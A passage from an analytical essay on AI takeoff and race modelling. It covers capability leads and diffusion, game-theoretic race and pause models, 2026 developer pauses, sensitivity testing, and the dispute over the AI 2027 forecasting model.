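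### A lead in time and a lead in size

Part of this disagreement is about how to measure a lead. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could gain such an advantage even in a gradual takeoff shared among many projects. Sytsma cites that post, but Kokotajlo later withdrew its key argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time.

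Kokotajlo compares two projects that keep all their discoveries secret to identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most of the leader's progress comes from public discoveries, which help both projects, its lead in time shrinks. When everyone innovates ten times as fast, a lead of three years becomes about four months unless the leader has collected ten times as many secrets. He still thought a decisive advantage was possible, for instance if a single corporation did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

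Sytsma's gaps measure ratios, which can behave differently from both. Suppose the follower repeats the leader's path exactly one year later. If the leader's capability doubles every year, the leader is always twice as capable. If the leader's capability instead doubles in the first year, rises fourfold in the second and eightfold in the third, the ratio goes from 2 to 4 to 8, although the follower is still one year behind. This is how an accelerating country could outgrow the others in Forethought's argument. Sytsma's gaps could also widen while the follower needed less and less time to reach the leader's current position. A modeller should therefore report both the ratio and the time.

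Researchers and commentators also disagree about how a takeoff would affect diffusion. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026), Sytsma observes that the cost of reproducing an AI capability tends to fall after someone has demonstrated it, as hardware, algorithms and public knowledge improve. This would make it easier to catch up with any given system. But a commenter on the LessWrong post *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks and spying would nearly stop once AI systems did all the research, because no human researcher would know the secrets and no human spy could join the team. If that is right, closing rates estimated from today's companies, whose staff can change jobs and talk, are too high for the period when a lead would matter most.

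## Adding imitation, racing and decisions to stop

If a follower repeats a leader's progress after a fixed delay, their capability gap equals the delay multiplied by the rate of progress. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by about 15 points a year, so a follower four months behind trails by 5 points. If progress becomes three times as fast and the delay stays the same, the gap grows to 15 points. In the earlier calibration of the index, 5 points correspond to 2.2 times the algorithmic efficiency and 15 points to 10 times. A faster takeoff can therefore concentrate capability even if followers copy as quickly as before.

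The delay may change. If it consists of research that AI can speed up, such as figuring out how a rival's method works, it might fall to 40 days, and the gap would remain at 5 points. Time spent waiting for chips, or for the leader to release a model, is much less likely to shrink. A modeller therefore has to decide what the delay consists of before multiplying it by a faster pace to get the gap.

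### What sets the lag

Followers learn from published methods, from staff who change employers and from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They can also train their own models on the outputs of a leader's models. Leaders can lengthen the lag by keeping methods secret or withholding models, and governments can lengthen it by restricting chip sales. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to promote secrecy. If so, a formal model should slow diffusion when the race speeds up.

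Catch-up efficiency, the rate at which the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls, roughly indicates how long copying takes. According to figures from Cunningham and colleagues, the training time needed to match GPT-2 has fallen about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's training compute needs about two and a half years to reach the leader's present level. If the follower also triples its compute every year, it needs about 14 months. Both estimates assume that the follower learns every new method immediately and that methods help small and large developers equally. The evidence on scale makes the second assumption doubtful.

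The lead in AI test scores can change within weeks. In early September 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra joint first on its Intelligence Index, with 53 points. By the end of the month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led alone with 58. Xiaomi claimed 46 points for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, then the leading open-weight model. The gap between the best closed and open models grew from about 7 points to 12 in three weeks, mostly because a new closed model came out. A formal model with one permanent leader can't represent this change of leader, and a single measurement of the gap is weak evidence of its trend.

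Public scores also leave out models that developers have not released. Suppose a follower releases a model four months after the leader releases an equally capable one. If the leader had used its model internally for six months before release, and the follower for only two, the internal lag is eight months. At 15 points a year, that is a gap of 10 points instead of 5. If the leader starts holding its models back longer, followers can appear to catch up while falling further behind. A takeoff model should use the internal lag, because developers use their internal models for research.

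Diffusion also affects how fast all developers advance. Burtsev extends his reproduction number to several developers and shows that shared improvements can amplify themselves even if no developer could sustain an acceleration alone. For example, if two developers each have a reproduction number of 0.8 and each also gains 0.3 from the other's improvements, the number for the pair is 1.1. In one of his illustrative scenarios, open developers go from roughly human-level AI to a much higher level in 2.8 years, while closed developers take 6.1 years despite putting in more effort (the open group puts in 20% less). Copying that keeps the gap small could therefore also speed up takeoff. But Burtsev set the effort levels by hand, and developers might choose different ones if they had to share their results.

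### A race in which carelessness helps

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal article 2016) presents a well-known early model of that choice. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

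A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 1, the team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose all teams know each other's capabilities, and the best team is 0.3 ahead of the second. If the best team chooses safety *s*, the second can win only by lowering its own safety to just under *s* − 0.3. Winning that way is worth *s* − 0.3 to the second team, and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is enmity. The two are equal when *s* = 0.3/*e*, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without the second team trying to win. That level is 0.6 when enmity is 0.5, but only 0.3 when enmity is 1, which makes the chance of disaster 70%. A bigger lead makes the winner safer in this model, so measures that help followers catch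 up could increase the danger.

The table shows the chance of disaster when skill matters a good deal (μ = 3), calculated with the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 40% | 50% | 54% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 8% | 16% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 17% | 33% |

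More teams usually increase the danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner out of many teams is rarely weak. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when teams know nothing, even about their own capability. A team that doesn't know its rank gains little from lowering safety slightly, because such a small change rarely decides who wins. But if it knows a rival is close, it can see that the change would decide the race.

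*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on this model to study a promise by AI companies to share extreme profits. Sharing makes losing the race less bad, much like lower enmity does. In the table, halving enmity among five fully informed teams reduces the chance of disaster from 54% to 33%.

### What changes when developers can react

In the race model, each team chooses its safety level once, so it cannot slow down after seeing a rival slow down, or speed up after discovering that a rival has cheated. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change their speed at any time. A safety threshold rises steadily, but more slowly than the firms' top speed. When the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster can occur that would end both firms' profits.

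Suppose that racing raises both firms' profits by 20% a year, that safety advances at half the top speed, and that going above the threshold brings a constant yearly hazard. Keeping pace with safety then raises profits by 10% a year, without risk. Both firms would be better off keeping pace if the hazard were above 10% a year. (The numbers are invented, but the calculation follows from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas.)

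Each firm still wants to be ahead, so they may race even if both prefer restraint. Fudenberg and Koh look for strategies that neither firm wants to abandon, given each firm's current capability and the current safety threshold. If the hazard is low enough, no such strategies keep both firms at a safe pace permanently. If it is high enough, mutual racing is not stable. In between, both racing and restraint are stable, and the parameters don't determine which happens.

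The later model also reverses the effect of information. Knowing a rival's capability is dangerous in a race with a single decision, but it supports restraint when firms can respond to what they see. If a firm can hide its progress until deployment, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so restraint is harder to sustain. The later model fits AI companies better on this point because they make many decisions over a takeoff. But it assumes that there are only two firms and that safety advances at the same rate whatever they do, so it can't show what happens if slowing capability research also slows safety research.

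*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion, because the harm from a catastrophe cancels out of each side's decision to race. For example, if winning is worth 10, losing is worth 2, and each side expects a further loss of 5 from a catastrophe whoever wins, then winning is worth 5 and losing −3. The difference is still 8, and a worse catastrophe wouldn't change it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that pauses reduces the danger to itself, so the harm does not cancel. The disagreement depends on whether one side can lower the risk by stopping. A country has little reason to stop if it expects its rival to build the same dangerous system a month later, but much more if it is two years ahead.

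Models also differ in how bad they assume a disaster is. In the race model, a disaster is no worse than losing when enmity is at its highest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives uncontrolled superintelligence a separate penalty, which can outweigh the benefit of a risky win. Governments in that model either pause completely or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. If racing otherwise guaranteed victory and pausing were worth nothing, a government that cared only about its expected payoff would race unless catastrophe was more than 5.7 times as bad as victory was good (0.85/0.15). Human extinction might exceed that threshold, though a commercial loss is unlikely to.

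*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development over several rounds, without knowing when the race would end. It compared how the level of risk, people's own attitudes to risk and their position in the race affected their choices, and found that falling behind led people to choose unsafe development. If companies behave similarly, a model should let each developer's caution depend on the gap between it and its rivals. But the participants had no boards, investors or regulators, so the size of the effect could be very different in companies.

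### The pace as a choice

Gan (2026) adds these incentives to a takeoff model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Each company chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research. Arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety research. Gan's takeoff runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

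Slowing down by a month reduces the cumulative hazard, which is the monthly danger of catastrophe added up over the takeoff. A company accepts the delay only if the reduction is large enough. With *N* companies, Gan's condition for a racing company is

reduction in hazard from one more month ≥ *N* × *r* + κ × (*N* − 1) × π

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. The first term contains *N* because each company bears only a share of the danger it adds. With three companies, *r* at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one-half, the right side is about 8.3%. Under a rule that bound all the companies, the same month of delay would be worthwhile for a reduction of only 0.25%, because one of them would win the prize anyway.

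| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies follow a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The row for three racing companies is an input. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. He then chose κ so that racing companies would spend the 50% he had assumed. The model therefore shows what would follow if a race took 18 months, but it isn't evidence that a race will take that long. If the full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, the model can't show even this, because no value of κ makes companies choose 50%.

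In the table, companies race harder when there are more of them, partly because Gan divides a fixed total danger among them. If each company instead adds a fixed amount of danger, companies may spend a smaller share on capability research as their number grows, but the total danger still rises in all the cases he calculated, from one company to five.

The 69 months also depend on the assumption that compute doubles every six months whatever the companies do. By the end, they have about 2,900 times as much compute as at the start, which is why 0.06% of it is enough to finish the takeoff. A real company that had agreed to use almost none of its chips for better models might buy far fewer of them, unless customers wanted the rest. Buying fewer chips would make the takeoff even longer, with unknown effects on the danger.

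Gan also finds that publishing every discovery immediately would slow companies to the same pace as the common rule, because no company could get ahead and each would weigh the whole danger of its research. In Burtsev's open scenario, sharing makes progress faster. The results differ because Gan lets companies reduce their effort when secrecy no longer benefits them, whereas Burtsev holds effort fixed. Gan's result requires complete and immediate publication, and he leaves out foreign rivals who could read the same papers. With partial publication, a model would need to include both effects, and sharing could speed up or slow down progress.

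### The pauses of 2026

Developers stopped some of their work in 2026. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it described in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic reported pausing its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models and would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

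These pauses followed safety incidents, so a modeller could let the chance of a pause rise with capability. Suppose each doubling of capability leads to one two-week pause. The pause adds only 8% to the time for a doubling that takes six months of research, but it doubles the time for one that takes two weeks. Every doubling then takes at least two weeks, so capability no longer becomes infinite in finite time. Short pauses that barely affect progress today could become the main limit on speed in a rapid takeoff, if developers kept pausing while racing each other.

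Some developers and governments have also tried to coordinate. Fudenberg and Koh write that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and that leaders of rival companies voiced support. Later that month, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. The accord does not limit speed, so in Gan's model each company still gains as much from going faster as it did before.

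Governments and the public can also act on chips. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in early 2026, a response that a smooth growth path for compute leaves out. If opposition increases as data centres multiply, compute growth should depend on how much has already been built. A stopped project might move elsewhere, so a count of cancellations doesn't show how much total compute was lost.

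### Chips accumulate during a pause

A pause in research doesn't necessarily stop the delivery of chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this situation for two countries. In the model, compute doubles every six months, and research capacity doubles every year because extra compute has diminishing returns. A takeoff that would have taken 18 months therefore takes 11.2 months after a 12-month pause at the start. The pause delays the end of the takeoff by 5.2 months, whereas a model in which research resumed at its old pace would give a delay of 12 months.

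A leader that pauses alone has to know how long it can stay ahead. In Gan's equation, the follower advances by its own research and by diffusion, which closes a constant fraction of the gap each month:

follower's speed = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

If the leader stops, diffusion slows as the gap closes, and the follower has to close the rest of the gap mostly through its own research. If the speed of that research is constant, the follower catches up after ln(1 + *u*)/δ months, where *u* is the initial ratio of diffusion to own research. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to reach a leader that has stopped, so the leader could wait longer than the lag suggests. The six- and 12-month figures come from judgements by the AI Futures Project. Together they imply that diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress, but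 nobody has measured this share. A follower with as much compute as the leader and no need for diffusion would catch up in 4.4 months.

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but the time needed to close it shrinks because a follower that secretly restarts can use all the chips that have arrived since the pause began. The follower needs 12 months to catch up if it cheats at the start, 8.6 months if it cheats after a year, and 5.7 months if it cheats after two. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to detect the cheating and respond, even though inspectors would see the same gap.

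Gan combines this with a simple game. He gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other doesn't respond in time. Monitoring detects a secret advance at a rate of *m* per month, and *w* is the number of months available to respond. Cheating doesn't pay if

*m* ≥ ln((3.2 − 1)/(2.5 − 1))/*w* = 0.383/*w*

But monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from a mutual pause, so *m* can be at most 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if *w* is at least 6.9 months. After 18.9 months, the follower's catch-up time falls below that, and the agreement is no longer worthwhile.

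The window shrinks because compute grows, but how long the agreement can last depends on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last at least 31.8 months, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement can't begin. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the agreement lasts 10.9 months. Gan also treats the growth of compute as exogenous, but it could slow if countries agreed to stop building data centres or if investors lost interest during the pause. The window would then shrink more slowly, and with no growth it would stay at 12 months. An agreement on research alone therefore needs stricter monitoring over time, while one that also covers chips might not.

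### Conclusions that fail when the pace is fixed

In Gan's model of competing companies, treating the pace of development as exogenous overstates how much safety measures help. If safety research becomes 25% more productive and companies keep racing at the same speed, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 63%. But safer development also makes speed less risky, so the companies race faster, and the chance falls only to 66%.

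The same mistake can make restraint by one company look slightly less useful than it is. If one of the three companies slowed to the pace of the common rule and its rivals carried on as before, the chance of catastrophe would be about 61%. In Gan's model, the rivals respond by reducing their research share from 50% to 35%, which lowers the chance to 57%. Both figures are far above the 6% under a rule that binds all three. But with three companies, a small act of restraint makes the others speed up if the prize is worth less than three times what each company would have without winning it.

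Adding a foreign rival to a model can even reverse a policy's effect. Gan models a ceiling on monthly risk that slows a country's developers whenever the danger gets too high. The ceiling lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65% without a rival, but raises the worldwide chance from 80% to 97% when a less careful rival is racing. The ceiling slows the leader late in the takeoff, when AI is most dangerous, and the rival catches up then. Gan fixes the rival's path in advance, so he doesn't show whether the rival would slow down too.

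The threshold for a software intelligence explosion assumes that research continues, so a decision to pause would make any date calculated from the threshold wrong without showing that the threshold itself was wrong.

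## Testing whether the result survives other assumptions

A modeller who has chosen the variables can still be unsure about the numbers in the equations, which is parameter uncertainty, or about the equations themselves, which is structural uncertainty. Modellers usually deal with parameter uncertainty by running the model thousands of times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges. Every run uses the same equations, so the resulting spread of dates or speeds leaves out structural uncertainty, though readers can easily mistake it for everything the modeller doesn't know. Adding runs gives a more precise estimate of that spread but doesn't correct errors in the equations.

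### From 16-hour tasks to 2,000-hour tasks

Suppose an AI system can do tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, and a modeller wants to know when AI will do tasks that take 2,000 hours, or about a year of work. The length of task AI can do must double about seven times. If each doubling takes four months, that will take about 28 months. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, it will take about 21 months. If each later one takes 10% more time, it will take about 38 months.

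| Each doubling takes | 2,000-hour tasks | 20,000-hour tasks | Tasks of any length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 21 months | 26 months | 40 months |
| The same time | 28 months | 41 months | Never |
| 10% more time than the last | 38 months | 67 months | Never |

Past data may fit all three patterns. If AI has just reached 16 hours, getting there from one hour would have taken 21 months in the top row, 16 in the middle row and 13 in the bottom row. If a single measurement were off by a factor of two, these figures would shift by about as much as they differ from one another.

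If a modeller assumes that every doubling takes the same time and draws that time from between three and five months, the results range from 21 to 35 months, so no number of draws will produce 38 months.

### A procedure for testing a result

If every doubling of the task length AI can handle takes four months, AI will reach 2,000-hour tasks in 28 months, four months after a two-year deadline.

The modeller should first vary one parameter at a time. Doubling times of three to five months give 21 to 35 months, as before. The target is also uncertain if 2,000-hour tasks are a proxy for something else, such as the ability to replace a programmer. Targets between 500 and 20,000 hours give 20 to 41 months. Either parameter can change the answer, so both are worth more research.

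Varying both together widens the range. Three-month doublings with the easier target give 15 months, and five-month doublings with the harder one give 51.

Parameters can be correlated, which makes some combinations of values more likely than others. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of improving much faster than expected at coding, and the same chance at choosing experiments. The chance of both is 1% if the two are independent, but could be almost 10% if whatever speeds up one also speeds up the other. The fastest takeoffs usually need several things to go fast at once, so drawing parameters independently, as Sytsma did for the parameter ranges in the RAND model, can make these takeoffs look too rare.

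The modeller then looks for the value at which the conclusion changes. If all doublings take the same time, AI meets the two-year deadline when each takes less than about 3.4 months. Readers can compare this threshold with new measurements themselves, which is harder to do with a probability.

Changing the equation comes last because it takes the most work. If the first doubling still takes four months but each later one is about 5% shorter than the one before, AI reaches the target in two years and the answer becomes yes. Such a small change would be hard to see in past data.

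A modeller can add the shrinkage as a new parameter and sample it like the others, which turns some structural uncertainty into parameter uncertainty. But this covers only one family of curves, and leaves out, for example, a task length that grows faster for two years and then levels off. Calculations of how much each input contributes to the uncertainty, such as Tadepalli's for efficiency progress, also hold the equations fixed.

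### The forecasting model behind AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published a forecasting model in April 2025 along with its scenario *AI 2027*. The model estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply.

The simpler of its two versions extrapolated METR's time horizon, measured as the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. The horizon started at 15 minutes, and the first doubling took 4.5 months. Eli Lifland, one of the two main forecasters, assumed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while the other assumed 1.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% probability to each doubling taking 10% less time than the last, 10% to each taking longer than the last, and the rest to all doublings taking the same time. The model then moved all the dates earlier to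 account for AI speeding up research along the way.

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by a computational physicist under the pen name titotal, argued that the shape of the assumed curve had little support and largely determined the result. If the horizon first doubles in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. The starting horizon and the target don't affect that limit. When a reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The simulations had treated the 10% and the 15 minutes as fixed.

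titotal also fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points. Both had three adjustable numbers, both bent upwards, and they fitted about equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other reached only a few months. In a further exercise, titotal drew six curves, each with a story about why some of the data should count more than the rest. They put the superhuman coder anywhere from 2026 to 2035, or never. titotal endorsed none of them, and they don't show that the AI Futures Project chose the wrong curve. They do show that the data could not have chosen it.

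The model also applied the speed-up from AI research to its equal doublings, so even these were not really equal. A reader who rejected shrinking doublings would still have found acceleration in every option except the least likely one.

The second version, which the forecasters preferred, included a sensitivity test that could not fail. This version began with the date when AI would score 1.5 on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. The forecasters took that score to be the level of the best human. They fitted a curve that levels off at a score of 2 and reported that ceilings between 1.75 and 2.25 made little difference. But all those ceilings are above 1.5, so the test didn't include any value that could have changed the answer. As titotal pointed out, AI would never reach the target with a ceiling of 1.4. The forecasters did have reasons to expect a high ceiling, since existing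 solutions already scored 1. The simulations used dates that each forecaster had estimated by judgement, partly informed by the fitted curve, rather than the curve itself.

Running the model backwards exposed an error that sampling could not have found. titotal calculated that the model implied a much larger speed-up from AI since 2022 than the 3% to 30% that one of the forecasters had estimated. This was mostly due to a bug in how the model filled in the years between the present and the superhuman coder. Fixing it moved the median date back by about nine months.

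### The reply

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (December 2025) agrees that many different curves fit the data. Correcting the mistakes found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, along with a few smaller ones, moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

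But they defended the assumption that each doubling takes less time than the last, and said they should have given it more than 45%. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, and a horizon never becomes infinite if every doubling takes the same time. They also argued that very long tasks depend on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so a two-thousand-year task should be only slightly harder for an AI that can do a thousand-year task.

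This is a reasonable argument that the curve must eventually bend upwards if such an AI is possible, but it gives much less support for any particular bend. Lifland tried to estimate the bend from his own experience of coding, without looking at what his answers implied. His comparison of hours with weeks implied that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last, and his comparison of weeks with years implied 30%. In the example of 2,000-hour tasks, 7% gives 23 months and 30% gives 12. He used a median of 8% in the next model because 30% fitted the past badly and seemed too aggressive.

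titotal objected that the original curve becomes implausible at long horizons. With the median parameters, AI would go from tasks of 1,000 work-years to tasks of 10,000 work-years in about five weeks, although the model counts the help that AI gives to research separately. It is hard to see what else could change that much in five weeks. The objection has most force for anyone who uses the curve to reach a very long horizon, such as Lifland's ten years, and less for a target of 1.5 months.

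The forecasters had a better answer to the 15-nanosecond objection. If doublings get easier as AI improves, a less capable AI should start with slower ones. Halving the starting horizon to 7.5 minutes would then lengthen the first doubling from 4.5 months to 5, and the horizon would reach infinity after 50 months instead of 45. Because the starting horizon and the first doubling time are correlated, changing only one tests a combination that the theory rules out.

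*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the dispute to different views on how closely a model must match past data. With only 11 data points and several adjustable parameters, a good match is weak evidence for a model, though a bad match is more informative, as the bug showed.

### Rebuilding the model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the model with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which adds experiment compute, assumes ideas get harder to find, and separates coding from "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. With Lifland's median parameters, the old model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder if doubling times shrink and September 2028 if they stay equal. The new model gives December 2031. The project breaks down the difference of about five years between January 2027 and December 2031 as follows.

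| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time horizon | 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute added as an input | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before it can do all the coding | 2 years |

The last row includes an assumption that the forecasters hadn't known they were making. In the old model, AI that doubled research productivity would permanently double the growth rate of software efficiency. This is equivalent to setting β to 0 in the Jones equation, so that ideas never get harder to find. The row also includes the bug and a less optimistic guess about how much AI would help in the meantime.

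About three of the five years therefore came from changing or correcting the equations, and more sampling from the old model would not have revealed that part of the shift. The project says that improving its model changed its views more than new evidence about AI did. But parameters can matter as much. According to the same document, Davidson's 2023 model predicted artificial general intelligence in 2040, and more recent data on compute and algorithms move this to the late 2020s or early 2030s with no change to the equations.

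The new structure also reversed a conclusion about takeoff. In the old model, once AI did all the research, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the last, so progress accelerated without any new chips. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the last if only research taste improves, so progress slows. Doublings still get faster in 38% of the simulations. Takeoff can be fast even if research taste alone doesn't make doublings faster, because the new model also lets compute grow.

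Fast outcomes tend to occur together in the simulations. Doublings speed up at least as strongly as in the old model in 17% of all simulations, but in 35% of those where a superhuman coder arrives in 2027. One reason is that the forecasters assumed that AI that improves quickly at coding probably also improves quickly at research taste.

The choice of curve still matters, but how much depends on the doubling time. Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, calculated that his date for AI that can do all of a company's coding would move from 2029 to 2034 if every doubling took the same time. With every doubling taking about four months, the faster recent pace, the date was 2030. A test that varied only the curve or only the doubling time would not have shown this interaction.

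### What changed in 2026

Some newspapers compared the old forecast's most likely year with the new model's median and reported a long delay. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team had considered 2027 close to the single most likely year. Kokotajlo's median had already moved later by the time they published. The most likely year comes before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists several articles that made this comparison.

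By August, the forecasts had moved slightly earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says the forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without a government slowing it down. The main milestone had also changed, from the superhuman coder to an "automated coder" that doesn't have to be as cheap to run. Any comparison with the earlier medians has to allow for both changes. The update also forecasts a somewhat slower takeoff, because the model now includes the time needed to train a new AI system before better algorithms can help.

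The forecasters had become dissatisfied with time horizons because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs or how much the curve bends. They added two other ways to set the capability an automated coder requires, one based on revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that its excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the excess would take about 21 months to grow from 1 to 19.

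That result is very sensitive to the starting value. It takes 44 months from a starting value of 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly a lower bound, but only 13 months from 4, the value Anthropic's staff reported. The staff surveys also suggest a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would shorten the 13 months to 9. Since the starting value of 4 and this doubling time come from the same surveys, a modeller who trusts one has reason to use the other.

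### When models agree

Kokotajlo got almost the same date from time horizons, uplift and revenue, which made him somewhat more confident in it. *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (2010), by the philosophers Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni, explains the reasoning behind this kind of inference. A model combines assumptions about the cause under study with others that only make the mathematics manageable, and a result could come from either. If economists replace one of the convenient assumptions and still get the result, it probably didn't depend on that assumption. A result shared by several models with different false assumptions is therefore less likely to come from any one of those assumptions. The paper presents this as a check on what a result depends on, and it doesn't replace evidence about the world.

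Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova (2011) object in *Buyer Beware* that the models compared in such tests are rarely independent. The models often share their central assumptions, and if one of these is false, they can all agree and still be wrong. Swapping one false assumption for another also doesn't show what would follow from a true one.

The objection applies to Kokotajlo's three dates. He chose the parameters before working out the results, which makes it less likely that he steered the dates towards each other. But all three methods use the same model to project how fast AI will improve, and differ only in how they set the level it has to reach. If the model overestimates the growth of compute, all three dates are too early. Their agreement is therefore almost no evidence about that growth, though it is evidence about the level AI has to reach.

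Kokotajlo used a fourth method, comparing real progress with the *AI 2027* scenario. The project estimates that AI has advanced about 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. At 75%, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. This check is more independent because it uses progress since the forecast, though it assumes that the relative pace will stay the same.

Sarma and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the whole field. They note that expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates for artificial general intelligence. They argue that agreement between independent methods strengthens the evidence, but warn that all the methods have significant limitations. People who answer surveys or bet on prediction markets can read the published models, so the methods are probably less independent than they look.

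The same problem affects takeoff models. Davidson's 2023 model, *GATE*, and the work of Eth and Davidson, Whitfill and Wu, and Tadepalli all build on a version of the Jones equation. They differ in what they count as research effort, whether they include experiments, and whether they separate capability from efficiency. They all find that progress accelerates if the returns to research are high enough, so this result doesn't depend on how any one of them treats chips or labour. But it could depend on a shared assumption, such as that ideas get harder to find at a steady rate as efficiency grows.

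The existence of a threshold for returns is robust across these models, but its level depends on how each model combines labour with experiment compute. The claim that AI research is already above the threshold is therefore not robust.

Burtsev provides a better test because he starts from a different equation and measures capability by how far the cost of a fixed set of tasks has fallen. The threshold of 1 remains, but the infinities disappear. In one version, research gets harder without limit as capability approaches the maximum that current methods can achieve. If the feedback from AI stays equally strong, a reproduction number that starts at 1.5 falls to 1 a third of the way to that maximum, and improvements stop amplifying themselves.

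Even the models' agreement on a threshold is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any model in which feedback competes with rising difficulty will have one. The threshold separates cases where a small improvement leads to further improvements that add up to more than its own size from cases where they add up to less. Modellers need measurements of the returns to tell which side AI research is on, and many of them rely on the same few historical estimates. Changing the equations won't reveal errors in those estimates.

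## When a scenario built on a simple model misleads

A takeoff model produces numbers, such as a range of dates or a threshold for the returns to research. A scenario describes one trajectory consistent with those numbers and adds dated events, actors and their decisions. The best-known example, *AI 2027*, follows a fictional company month by month.

Sarma and colleagues argue that planners should use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of debating exact probabilities. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely one is, because it is plausible and would have enormous consequences. Sarma and colleagues would treat advanced AI the same way and decide in advance which observations should change the plan. For example, planners who assume slow progress should reconsider once AI systems can finish software projects of several weeks on their own, or once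 AI has largely automated more than half of AI research.

A scenario can be useful even if it never comes true, but it misleads when readers draw a conclusion that its underlying model can't support.

### Conditions that get lost

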